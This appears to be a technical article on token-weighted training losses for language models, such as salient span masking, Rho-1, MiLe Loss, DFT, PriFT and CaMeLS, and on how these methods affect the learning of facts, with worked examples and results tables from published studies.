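The model learns to give a name 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or 73%, of the time. "Telford" is still twice as likely as "Brunel", so the model is no better at telling which name is right. If Telford did design the bridge, a chatbot that samples from these probabilities names the wrong person 29% of the time instead of 16%. When it names a designer, it is still correct 60% of the time. A program that always picks the most likely token switches from the vague "a" to "Telford".

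The weight multiplies the odds of a name, so in this example a weight of 2 would give the name a probability of 57% and a weight of 10 would give it 87%. If every function word had a weight of zero, the model that minimizes the loss would never output function words, because nothing in training would push their scores up. Zhang and Chen could safely train on answers alone because in their artificial sentences the preceding text determined where the answer stood.

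The shift disappears where only one continuation occurs, since a probability of 100% remains 100% after renormalising. This explains a result with image classifiers. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) gave one class up to 256 times the weight of another. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but for most ratios the effect later vanished. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theory of this fading for models that can separate the training examples perfectly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that a simple linear model that could not separate the examples kept favouring the class with more weight.

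Pretraining resembles the inseparable case, because the same short phrase continues in many ways and the model sees most texts only once or a few times. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset is closer to the separable case, because the model can memorise each continuation. So the shift should be stronger in pretraining. Researchers can check for the shift by comparing how often the weighted and unweighted models give a name at the same positions in held-out text.

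There are ways to avoid the shift. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that a weighted loss keeps the true probabilities as its best solution if it first applies the weights to the model's own probabilities and renormalises them:

loss = −w(y) ln [w(y) q(y) ÷ Σ w(v) q(v)]

With a weight of 1 on names and 0 on everything else, this loss trains the model on which name comes next, given that a name does. It does not train the model on how often names occur, so the model has to learn that from ordinary training on all tokens. The formula needs a weight for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but a recogniser labels only the token that occurred. If each vocabulary item has a fixed weight, a simpler remedy is to divide the trained model's probabilities by the weights and renormalise. In the bridge example, this restores the original 40%.

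### Normalising the weights

A weight also changes the size of each step. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban et al., 2026) shows that a weight w between 0 and 1 gives the same gradient as an unweighted loss with a softer target, which mixes the observed token and the model's current prediction in proportions w and 1 − w. If the observed token is "Warsaw" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, a weight of 0.25 sets its target to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 1. Extending the formula to a weight of 4 would give a target of 3.4, which is not a probability. Such a weight acts as a higher learning rate for that token.

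Suppose a tenth of all tokens are facts with a weight of 4 and the rest have a weight of 1. The average weight is 1.3. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to using weights of 3.08 and 0.77, which average 1, with a learning rate 30% higher. A comparison with an unweighted model at the original learning rate would therefore mix the effect of the relative weights with the effect of the higher learning rate. Shao's team acknowledges this problem in its own experiments, where every weight was at least 1.

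Adam cancels most of a constant factor because it divides by the recent size of the gradients. It does not cancel a factor that changes from batch to batch, so a batch full of dates still produces a larger step. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scale by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a variant of Adam. Equal weights gave an average accuracy of 23.5%. Weighting each token by the model's own probability for it gave 35.9%, and 35.8% after they rescaled the weights to average 1 in every batch. Another weighting scheme gained 2.7 points from the same rescaling. Scale did not explain the benefit of weighting in this experiment, but its effect was large enough to change the ranking of methods with similar results.

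A fact token's weight also depends on whether the weights are scaled to average 1 over each document or over the whole corpus. If fact tokens start with a weight of 4 and other tokens with a weight of 1, scaling each document separately gives a fact token a weight of 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, in a table of dates where half the tokens are facts. In an essay where 2% are facts, the weight is 3.8. Dividing by one constant for the whole corpus gives fact tokens the same weight in both.

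Unequal weights make the gradient noisier, even after normalising. If all tokens contribute equally noisy gradients, a weighted batch of T tokens is as noisy as an equally weighted batch of (Σw)² ÷ Σw² tokens. For the weights of 4 and 1, this is 68% of T.

A fair test therefore needs at least two comparison models. One should have equal weights and a learning rate tuned as carefully as the weighted model's. Another should have the same token weights shuffled at random among the tokens, which keeps their average and spread but breaks the link with facts. Shao and colleagues ran a shuffled control and concluded that their controls did not fully separate the benefit of weighting the intended tokens from the benefit of unequal weights in general.

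## Weighting names, dates and sentence endings by rule

The simplest way to give facts more of the training signal is a fixed rule, such as training only on names and dates or only on the second half of each sentence. Several groups have trained models with such rules and measured how many facts the models could recall. Most of these studies also changed the training text or let the model see the words on both sides of a gap, so the total improvement does not show how much the token weights contributed.

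### Salient span masking

Guu and colleagues introduced salient span masking in 2020 for a model that looks up documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, applied it to T5, a family of Google language models, to improve closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer factual questions from its parameters alone. The procedure has four steps:

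1. Split English Wikipedia into sentences.
2. Find names with a named-entity recogniser and dates with a search pattern, and drop sentences that contain neither.
3. Pick one name or date in each sentence (the salient span) and replace it with a marker for a gap.
4. Give the model the rest of the sentence and train it to write the missing words.

The Curie sentence might become "Marie Curie was born in [gap] in 1867." Only "Warsaw" then counts in the loss. The other tokens have zero weight but remain in the context.

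Training a model to fill gaps differs from weighting the tokens of an ordinary left-to-right model in two ways. The model can use the words after the gap, here the year. The gap also marks where the missing words belong, so the model does not have to predict whether the writer would give a name. This avoids the problem in the bridge example, where extra weight on names made the model produce them too often. That bias would do little harm in a quiz, because most quiz questions ask for a name.

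T5's original training did not weight every token equally either. It hid a random 15% of the tokens and trained the model to restore only those. In a sentence with two names, salient span masking hides each name half the time, compared with 15% of the time under random masking. The model therefore gets about three times as much practice on each name, and none on the grammar.

### Gains on trivia questions

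Roberts and colleagues trained two T5 models of about 11 billion parameters in this way for 100,000 additional steps. They then fine-tuned the models on three question sets: TriviaQA (from quiz leagues), WebQuestions and Natural Questions (both from web searches). Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. T5.1.1 is a version of T5 pretrained only on unlabelled text.

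| Questions | T5 | T5 with salient span masking | T5.1.1 | T5.1.1 with salient span masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, test set | 50.1 | 60.5 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| TriviaQA, development set | 42.3 | 51.0 | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| WebQuestions | 37.2 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 42.8 |
| Natural Questions | 32.6 | 34.8 | 32.8 | 35.2 |

Both models gained more than 9 points on the TriviaQA test set, and 8.7 and 9.0 points on the development set. By comparison, enlarging T5 from 3 to 11 billion parameters had raised its score by about 7 points.

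These gains came from the choice of tokens to predict, not from the extra training on Wikipedia. When Roberts and colleagues continued training on Wikipedia articles with random gaps, the scores hardly changed, possibly because T5 had already seen much of Wikipedia. They then put random gaps into the sentences they had used for salient span masking, and again found no significant improvement. This is good evidence that a model can learn more facts when more of its training targets are facts.

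But the two kinds of gap also give the model different inputs. Random gaps can hide part of a name and leave the rest as a clue, whereas salient span masking hides the whole name. Changing the input can matter even when the weights stay equal. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replace random input tokens with other tokens while training a left-to-right model to predict the original text. They report that this reduces the need for paraphrased copies of a document when teaching a model new facts. However, hiding words cannot fully explain T5's gains, since random gaps hide words too.

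Salient span masking also gives the model practice at writing short names and dates, which the questions require. Fine-tuning on the questions teaches the same skill, so this practice probably explains only part of the gain.

Higher recall did not stop the models from making things up. Roberts and colleagues note that T5 produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure. Even with salient span masking, about 40% of its answers on the TriviaQA test set did not match a reference answer. Some of these were probably correct, because exact matching is strict. When they checked 150 Natural Questions answers that had been scored as wrong, 20 differed from the reference answer only in phrasing, and for another 20 the list of reference answers was incomplete.

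### Random, salient and learned masks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training*, trained BART, a much smaller model than T5-11B, on the same Wikipedia text with different masks. Besides random and salient masks, they tested a learned mask they had introduced in *Studying Strategically* (2020). To make this mask, they trained a small network on passages containing the answers to known questions, so that it could pick out the phrases most likely to be answers. The table gives exact-match scores for the 140-million-parameter BART after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. The learned mask in the table was trained on TriviaQA.

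| Additional training | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21.8 | 26.2 | 23.7 |
| rewrite the whole damaged text | 22.9 | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| restore a random 15% of tokens | 22.9 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| restore one named entity | 23.6 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| restore the most likely answer | 24.7 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Salient span masking raised the TriviaQA score by 1.8 points, but random masking raised it by 1.1, so choosing names over random spans added only 0.7. The choice may matter more in larger models. For a BART model with 406 million parameters, salient span masking added 2.0 points, while rewriting the whole text added almost nothing.

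The second and third rows also bear on the argument that equal weights correct themselves. A model that rewrites the whole text must predict many words that it can copy from the input. Removing these words from the loss made no difference on TriviaQA, as one would expect if easy tokens contribute little to the gradient, although the two runs also damaged the text in different ways. Neither run shows the effect of removing words that could have been chosen differently, because those remain hard to predict.

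On Natural Questions, models trained with random, salient and learned masks scored within 0.3 points of one another. Ye and colleagues suspect that this test measures little of what a model learns in pretraining. A BART model fine-tuned on the questions from random parameters, without pretraining, still scored about 20% on the development set. Models trained with random and salient masks also both scored 81.7% at matching names to Wikipedia pages.

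Salient span masking made some results worse. On WIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about processes, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 69.3%, while rewriting the whole text raised it to 73.1%. On a test of writing conversational replies, models trained with random or salient masks both scored slightly below the model with no additional training. Ye and colleagues recommend training on whole sentences when a task requires long answers. This matters for chatbots, which need to write full sentences as well as recall names.

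The learned mask selected more proper nouns and fewer common nouns, numbers and adjectives than salient span masking. It had learned what TriviaQA questions are about, so its advantage there does not show that the model learned more facts in general, and on WebQuestions it did no better than salient span masking. In *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), masks based on difficulty instead favoured adverbs, subordinating conjunctions, numbers and verbs.

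### Masks for time expressions

In *Salient Span Masking for Temporal Understanding*, Cole, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) used a parser that finds dates and other time expressions, such as "3 days", "next Monday" and "every 4 years". They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5.1.1 to restore one such expression per sentence. For comparison, they trained other copies with the usual salient spans or with names only.

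On SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, hiding names helped more than hiding time expressions:

| Hidden words | SituatedQA, exact match | Natural Questions, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| no additional training | 19.8 | 32.4 |
| time expressions | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| names | 22.8 | 34.5 |
| names and dates | 23.1 | 34.6 |
| names and time expressions | 24.6 | 35.2 |

Cole's team concludes that salient span masking works mainly because it selects informative sentences, not because of the words it hides. In 45% of the sentences where the model had to restore a name, it could also read a time expression. But the team compared only masks that hide factual words. Separating the effect of the sentences from that of the mask would require putting random gaps in the same sentences, a test the team left to future work. Roberts and colleagues had already run that test for closed-book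 questions and found no significant gain from the sentences alone. Sentence selection may matter more for questions about time, but the evidence for that is indirect.

The choice of mask had its largest effect on a test in which a model chooses suitable time expressions for a conversation. Without fine-tuning, the score was 37.6% for the original T5.1.1, 67.2% after salient span masking and 77.5% after training on time expressions. After fine-tuning on conversations, all three scored about 84%. Most of the advantage before fine-tuning may therefore have come from practice at the task, which fine-tuning could also provide.

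The study's headline result is a gain of 5.8 points from salient span masking over the best previously published results, averaged across three tests about time. The gain over the same T5.1.1 model without the additional training was 2.2 points.

### The sentence completion loss

Lee and colleagues tested a rule on ordinary left-to-right models, so their study tests token weights more directly than work on masked models such as T5 and BART, which use the text on both sides of a gap. They illustrate why the later part of a sentence matters more to its truth with the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", in which nothing is wrong until after "is".

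Their sentence completion loss sets a pivot in each sentence and gives every token before it a weight of zero. The model still reads those tokens, and no words are hidden. The researchers tried three ways to place the pivot:

- halfway through the sentence
- at a random point between 25% and 75% of its length
- at the main word of the sentence, which a grammatical parser identifies

The halfway rule did about as well as the others, so they recommend it as the simplest.

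In the nine-token Curie sentence, the halfway rule removes "Marie Curie was born" and keeps "in Warsaw in 1867" and the full stop. The place and the year then account for 78% of the loss instead of 24%. The rule works less well when a fact comes early. If the sentence began "In 1867", the year would have a weight of zero.

The rule also changes which sentences the model learns from at each position. For example, the sixth token counts only in sentences of at most about twelve tokens, so the model learns what comes sixth from short sentences alone. It gets almost no training on how to begin a sentence. In continued training, the model can rely on what it learned before, but a model trained this way from the start might never learn to do so.

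Lee and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. They also put the title of the article in front of each sentence, because a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" does not say who "he" is. They then had the model continue factual prompts and measured two things. The entity error is the share of named entities in the output that do not appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. The supported share is the percentage of continuations that follow from a Wikipedia sentence, in the judgement of another model. They sampled text in the usual way and also with a method that reduces randomness as each sentence progresses:

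| Training | Entity error, usual sampling | Entity error, less random | Supported share, usual sampling | Supported share, less random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 52.4% | 42.1% | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| Wikipedia | 52.5% | 42.7% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with titles | 34.4% | 27.6% | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia with titles and halfway loss | 31.6% | 23.6% | 7.6% | 17.4% |

Training on Wikipedia alone did not reduce factual errors. Adding titles lowered the entity error by 18 points with the usual sampling, and the sentence completion loss lowered it by only 3 more. The titles probably helped partly by keeping the output on the subject of the page, where more of the names would match. The sentence completion loss had a larger effect on the supported share, roughly doubling it with either sampling method.

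The last two rows can be compared fairly directly because both models read the same text from left to right. The comparison supports the claim that equal weights are not best for factual accuracy, but the effect on false names was modest. Lee and colleagues did not test the loss without titles, so it is unclear whether it would help on ordinary text. They also did not run a control that applied the loss to a random half of each sentence's tokens, so part of the improvement may not come from the emphasis on later words.

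The new loss also made the output more repetitive. With the less random sampling, repetition rose from 8.0% to 14.4%. Output that restates a true prompt can count as supported even if the model recalls nothing new, so some of the gain under this sampling method may be misleading. With the usual sampling, repetition rose only from 0.3% to 1.4%, which seems too small an increase to explain the gain under that method.

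Using the titles and the loss together reduced the entity error of a 530-billion-parameter model from 33.3% to 18.3% with the usual sampling. The researchers did not test either change separately at that size. The output also became less varied, with the share of distinct four-word sequences falling from 0.90 to 0.68.

### Fixed weights in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly used rule-based weights and masks for purposes other than factual recall. *MaskSearch* (2025) extends salient spans to technical terms and numbers, but it trains search agents that can look up the missing words. In *POTracker*, Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write reports of power cuts. Some of their comparison runs gave extra weight to the formatting tags around the data rather than to the times and customer numbers inside them.

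In the closest recent test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five left-to-right models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, changing only the loss, which they weighted by TF-IDF. The longest stretch that the models copied from the training text became 14% shorter on average when the researchers trained small sets of added parameters, and 58% shorter when they trained all the parameters of the smallest model.

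Their version of TF-IDF does not consistently favour facts. It multiplies a token's count in the passage by

ln [(1 + N) ÷ (1 + number of passages that contain the token)] + 1

where N is the number of recent passages used for the count. In the copying experiments, N was 128. A year that occurs once in one passage gets a score of 5.2 before normalisation. The word "the" occurs in nearly every passage, so the logarithm is close to zero, but if it occurs twelve times in a passage, its score is about 12. "The" can therefore get more than twice the weight of a fact mentioned once.

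The tests also do not measure closed-book recall, because Li and colleagues asked questions about a passage that the model could read. The weighted models gave fewer exact answers in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, which the researchers regard as noise. One of their examples suggests that less copying can mean less recall. After fine-tuning with equal weights, a model correctly reproduced a training passage about soldiers who moved to an arsenal in November 1860. The weighted model instead wrote that the arsenal closed in 1917 and gave a figure for the size of the US military. Hu and colleagues offer a closer test of factual recall, with salient-span and TF-IDF weights as baselines for their learned weights.

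*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports on the opposite approach, in which models were pretrained on text with anonymised names. These models had a higher loss than ordinary models, partly because names help to predict the words around them, but they were substantially better at answering questions from retrieved documents. Giving names more weight may therefore be less useful, or even harmful, for a chatbot that answers from documents instead of from memory.

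## Letting a model choose the token weights

A fixed rule gives a name the same weight whether or not the model being trained can already predict it. Weights set by a model can instead depend on what is left to learn. They may come from a reference model trained on selected text, from the uncertainty of the model being trained, or from a small network that learns which tokens help answer questions.

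### Rho-1 and its four loss patterns

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, began by tracking the loss on individual tokens. They continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. After every billion tokens they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens, and at the end they fitted a straight line to each token's losses:

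| Pattern | Criterion | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | the line fell by more than 0.2 | 26% |
| Staying low | changed by at most 0.2, last loss at or below the average | 51% |
| Staying high | changed by at most 0.2, last loss above the average | 11% |
| Rising | the line rose by more than 0.2 | 12% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned about half of the tokens and that tokens with a persistently high loss were probably unpredictable. But a high loss can also come from a fact that the training text never stated. The tokens with the most erratic losses came mostly from messy text, such as gibberish, timetables and bibliographic references. Timetables and references consist largely of names, dates and numbers, so text that looks like noise can include facts.

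### Selecting tokens by excess loss

Rho-1 turns this observation into a training method:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way on a small, carefully chosen dataset.
2. Run it over the large training corpus and record its loss on every token.
3. In each batch, subtract this loss from the training model's loss to get the excess loss.
4. Train only on the fraction k of tokens with the highest excess loss. The others stay in the context.

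For a batch of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1 ÷ kT) × [sum of ln p(token) over the selected tokens]

Lin and colleagues set k to 60% for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At 60%, each selected token has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, and every other token has a weight of zero. Selecting this many tokens limits how much the method can favour facts. If 15% of the tokens are factual and the method selects them all, they make up 25% of the selected tokens.

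Because the subtraction cancels unavoidable loss, a token such as "Marie" has an excess loss close to zero.

The subtraction also pulls the training model towards the reference model. Take the earlier example, in which the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2, "Poland" 0.3 and "1867" 0.06, and suppose the reference model gives them the correct probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The excess loss is 0.92 nats if the text continues with "Warsaw", 1.61 with "1867" and −0.41 with "Poland". Rho-1 would probably train on the first two and skip the third, which moves the model's probabilities towards the correct ones. But suppose the reference model has wrongly learned 1868 and gives "1867" only 0.02. The excess loss on the correct year is then −1.10 nats, and Rho-1 would probably skip it.

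### How much of Rho-1's gain came from curated data

On nine mathematics and science tests, Rho-1 did far better than ordinary training on the same web pages. The table gives accuracy on three of the tests and the average over all nine:

| Model and training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Science exams (MMLU-STEM) | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, all tokens | 6.4% | 2.4% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
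| TinyLlama, Rho-1 | 29.8% | 14.0% | 24.7% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, all tokens | 42.9% | 22.2% | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Rho-1 | 66.9% | 31.0% | 54.6% | 66.2% |

Scores on the science exams, which depend most on factual knowledge, improved by only about 2 points. TinyLlama's scores on these exams are also close to the 25% that guessing among four answers would give.

Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, partly written by GPT models and partly selected by people. The comparison models, which trained on all tokens, were not exposed to this material, even indirectly.

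In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself instead of curated data, and discarded the tokens on which its loss or uncertainty was high. The average on six of the tests rose by at most 3.3 points, from 21.5% to 24.8%. With the curated reference, Rho-1's average on the same tests works out at 44.1%, a gain of 22.6 points. The curated data probably explains most of the gap, but maybe not all of it, because the two methods also scored tokens differently.

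The uncurated version also works against learning rare facts, because it discards tokens the reference model predicts poorly. When it kept only half of the tokens, accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

In a more general experiment, Lin and colleagues continued training TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The reference model had trained on 1.9 billion tokens from collections of instructions and answers for chatbots. Rho-1 raised the average score on 15 tests by 6.8 points, with gains of more than 10 points in code and mathematics. The tests included exams such as MMLU, which mix recall with reasoning, but the study did not test factual recall alone.

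The study tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, and its authors note that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful text without help. They suggest training a reference model to emphasise truthfulness but did not try it. Someone could test the claim about facts by weighting tokens with a reference model trained on reliable encyclopedic text, then comparing the resulting model with one trained directly on the same text.

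### Later tests and successors of Rho-1

*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) compared Rho-1's selection with a random selection of tokens while fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model, to write code. On four tests of general ability, Rho-1 did worse than random selection:

| Tokens used | ARC-C (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (exams) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
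| all | 55.7% | 57.3% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| random selection | 54.4% | 56.4% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| Rho-1 selection | 53.9% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 36.9% |

These tests measure the side effects of training on code, so they do not contradict Rho-1's gains in the subject its reference data covered. They suggest that selecting tokens for one purpose can harm other abilities. Lin and colleagues had also seen the loss on unselected tokens rise significantly, but observed no harm from it.

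Other researchers object to using a reference model. *ESLM* (2025) argues that such models take a lot of compute to train and may not generalise well. It drops the separate model and selects "high-risk" tokens using scores from an early layer of the model being trained. This saves compute, but the method can no longer subtract a reference model's loss to distinguish facts the model hasn't learned from places where several wordings would fit. *ssToken* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, says reference models bring substantial gains over training on all the data but calls for more practical methods. Li and colleagues say they use fixed TF-IDF weights partly because of the resources a second model requires.

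### Raising the weight where the model is uncertain

A model can weight tokens using its own predictions, without a reference model. In *MiLe Loss*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2023) start by observing that rare tokens are harder to predict. They divided the vocabulary of the 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA model into three groups by frequency. The most frequent tokens, which make up 80% of the text, had a perplexity of about 4. The next 15% had a perplexity of about 14, and the rarest 5% about 16. If these figures are exponentials of average losses, the three groups account for roughly 69%, 23% and 8% of the loss, so equal weights already give the rarest tokens a larger share of the loss than of the text.

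Focal loss, a method from image recognition, multiplies each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Su and colleagues object that a low p does not always mean the model has something to learn. After "I like playing", the model may give "basketball" a probability of only 0.18 because football and golf are just as plausible.

MiLe Loss uses the entropy of the whole prediction instead. If q(v) is the model's probability for token v, then

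H = −Σ q(v) ln q(v)

token weight = (1 + H)^γ

Su and colleagues set γ to 1. The weight is then 1 when the model is certain and rises to 11.4 when it spreads its probability evenly over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

The weight is fixed before the next token is known. If training treats it as a constant, predicting the true probabilities still minimizes the expected loss, as with any weight that depends only on the preceding text. Focal loss does not have this property, because its weight depends on which token comes next.

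Su and colleagues trained models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. On eight tests, mostly of common sense, with no examples in the prompt, the smallest model averaged 49.1% with equal weights, 49.5% with focal loss and 49.9% with MiLe Loss. They also tested closed-book question answering and report that MiLe Loss consistently did better than both alternatives. The 0.8-point gain over equal weights is small, however, and an average over mostly common-sense tests does not show whether the model learned more facts.

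MiLe Loss also raises the weight wherever the writer simply had many good options, not only where the model lacks a fact.

### Lowering the weight on improbable tokens

Several fine-tuning methods instead give less weight to tokens that the model considers improbable. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, and some of their tokens may fit poorly with what the model has already learned. Large updates on those tokens can lead to overfitting and damage existing knowledge. Wang and colleagues explain in *PriFT* that Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) therefore multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for it. A related method, TALR, uses a power of this probability with a minimum weight, and ProFit drops every token whose probability is below a threshold.

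Four invented positions show how differently the rules treat a rare fact:

| Position | Probability of the next token | Entropy (nats) | Focal weight | MiLe weight | DFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar grammar | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Open choice among ten equally likely words | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Unknown birthplace, 500 towns equally likely | 0.002 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 0.002 |
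| Unknown birthplace, 95% on a wrong town | 0.002 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.002 |

MiLe Loss gives the birthplace in the third row about twice as much weight as the open choice, and DFT gives it one fiftieth as much. But MiLe Loss gives little extra weight to the birthplace in the last row, where the model is confidently wrong and a chatbot would be most likely to state a falsehood.

DFT weights each token by its probability, p, so the push on the next token's score is p(1 − p) instead of the usual 1 − p. This push is largest when p is 0.5, so the method concentrates on what the model has partly learned. The push is 0.02 for the familiar grammar, 0.09 for the open choice and 0.002 for either birthplace, which makes it ten times as large for familiar grammar as for an unknown fact.

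DFT also changes the probabilities that the model learns. Multiplying the gradient of a log probability by the probability itself gives the gradient of the plain probability. On average, training therefore raises

Σ p(v) q(v)

where p(v) is the true probability and q(v) the model's. This sum is largest when the model puts all its probability on the single most common continuation. After "Marie Curie was born in", that would be "Warsaw" every time, even though writers choose it only half the time.

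For the bridge whose designer the model had not learned, the most common continuation was "a", as in "a local firm", at 36%. Extra weight on names pushed the model towards naming someone, whereas DFT would push it towards this vague wording. With DFT, the model would name the wrong designer less often, but it would not have learned the right one. On a test that counts only false statements, this change could look like better knowledge.

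### PriFT and the choice of probabilities

DFT's weights come from the model being trained, so they change as it learns. Wang and colleagues show that this creates a feedback loop, in which the model learns little from a token that starts with a low weight, so the weight stays low. They sorted the tokens of 64 held-out answers into five groups by their probability before fine-tuning. During DFT, probabilities in the most probable groups rose quickly towards one, while those in the least probable group fell towards zero.

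PriFT takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. The simpler version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by the frozen model's probability for that token. Because the weights no longer change, the formula from the discussion of the bridge applies, and the model learns the true probability times the weight, renormalised. With the earlier figures for "Marie Curie was born in", the result is:

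| Next token | True probability | Frozen model's probability | Learned with PriFT-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 50% | 20% | 56% |
| Poland | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| 1867 | 30% | 6% | 10% |

The model no longer puts everything on one token, but it still gives too little probability to a fact it knew poorly at the start. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that important tokens in knowledge-heavy subjects may start with a low probability, and that PriFT-prob then suppresses the updates the model needs.

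The second version, PriFT-mass, adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens that are no more likely than the actual next token, and keeps that token if the sum is at least 0.5. In the table of four positions, it would keep the first three and drop the birthplace, where the model was confident in a wrong answer. It can therefore teach facts where the model has no strong expectation, but it does little to correct confident errors.

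The next table compares the methods on mathematics, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on medical exams, with LLaMA-2-7B. The mathematics scores are averages over five tests, for which each model tried every problem 16 times:

| Training | Maths, average accuracy | Maths, solved at least once in 16 tries | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% | 31.4% |
| equal weights | 23.5% | 55.5% | 33.5% |
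| DFT, current probabilities | 35.9% | 53.9% | 31.6% |
| PriFT-prob, frozen probabilities | 39.7% | 68.6% | 38.1% |
| PriFT-mass, frozen probabilities | 40.7% | 69.6% | 42.0% |

DFT and PriFT-prob differ only in which model's probabilities they use, so comparing them gives good evidence for using the frozen model. DFT raised the average accuracy but reduced the number of problems that the model could solve at all, as one would expect if it concentrates on a single continuation. DFT did worse than equal weights in the medical results, which are the most relevant to facts. Adding a penalty to DFT for moving away from the original model gave 42.4% on the medical exams, about the same as PriFT-mass.

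The frozen copy has to be made before fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues used a copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples, much of the benefit disappeared. A stronger model did not reliably provide better token weights. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.4% on the mathematics tests with token weights from its own frozen copy and 30.4% with those from the 7-billion-parameter version.

An experiment with 10,000 medical examples complicates the case for lowering the weight on improbable tokens. Using the frozen model's predictions, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on different halves of the tokens:

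| Tokens used | Average accuracy on medical exams |
|---|---|
| all, equal weights | 33.4% |
| all, weighted by probability | 35.8% |
| more probable half | 30.6% |
| less probable half | 35.7% |
| half with lower entropy | 27.4% |
| half with higher entropy | 33.9% |

Training on the less probable half of the tokens worked better than training on the more probable half or on all tokens. But weighting tokens by their probability did just as well, possibly because both methods put less emphasis on tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. Equal weights may therefore waste some training in a knowledge-heavy subject, but the experiment does not show that improbable tokens should get less weight.

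Entropy weights did not help in fine-tuning. EAFT, like MiLe Loss, gives more weight to uncertain predictions. Fine-tuning with it led to scores of 23.1% on the mathematics tests and 31.3% on the medical exams, both slightly lower than with equal weights. None of these tests involved writing long factual text or counting a model's false statements.

### The two training loops of CaMeLS

Loss, entropy and probability measure how well a model predicts a token, but not whether anyone would need to know it. Hu and colleagues address this by learning the weights from questions. They take an outdated closed-book question-answering model, train it on a stream of new documents, and then ask it questions about those documents without giving it the text. With equal token weights, training produced almost no improvement, even with a well-tuned learning rate.

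Their explanation is that noisy tokens overwhelm the gradient from facts, which can have surprisingly small losses. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest", a slightly outdated model may find "Rishi" fairly plausible, because Sunak was already a prominent politician. "Reports" gets a low probability because it is the first word of a sentence. If the two probabilities were 0.25 and 0.001, the losses would be 1.4 and 6.9 nats, but the gradients on the correct tokens' logits would differ much less, with magnitudes of 0.75 and 0.999.

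Their method, CaMeLS, trains a small weighting model with two nested loops:

1. The weighting model reads a document and assigns a weight to each token.
2. In the inner loop, a small question-answering model takes one training step on the weighted loss.
3. The updated model answers a question about the document, and the program measures its loss on the correct answer.
4. In the outer loop, the program adjusts the weighting model to reduce this loss. A penalty discourages changes in the question-answering model's predictions on unrelated web text.

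The mathematics of the outer loop is simple for a single document. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on token i, wᵢ its weight and α the learning rate. The inner step is

new parameters = old parameters − α × Σ wᵢ gᵢ

Let G be the gradient of the loss on the answer, measured at the new parameters. The slope of that loss with respect to a token's weight is then

−α × (gᵢ · G)

The dot product gᵢ · G is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. Learning the token then also helps with the question, so the outer loop raises the token's weight. If the question is where Marie Curie was born, the dot product would probably be positive for "Warsaw" but probably not for the first word of the next sentence. The dot product measures how useful a token is for learning the fact, which neither the size of the loss nor the size of the gradient can do.

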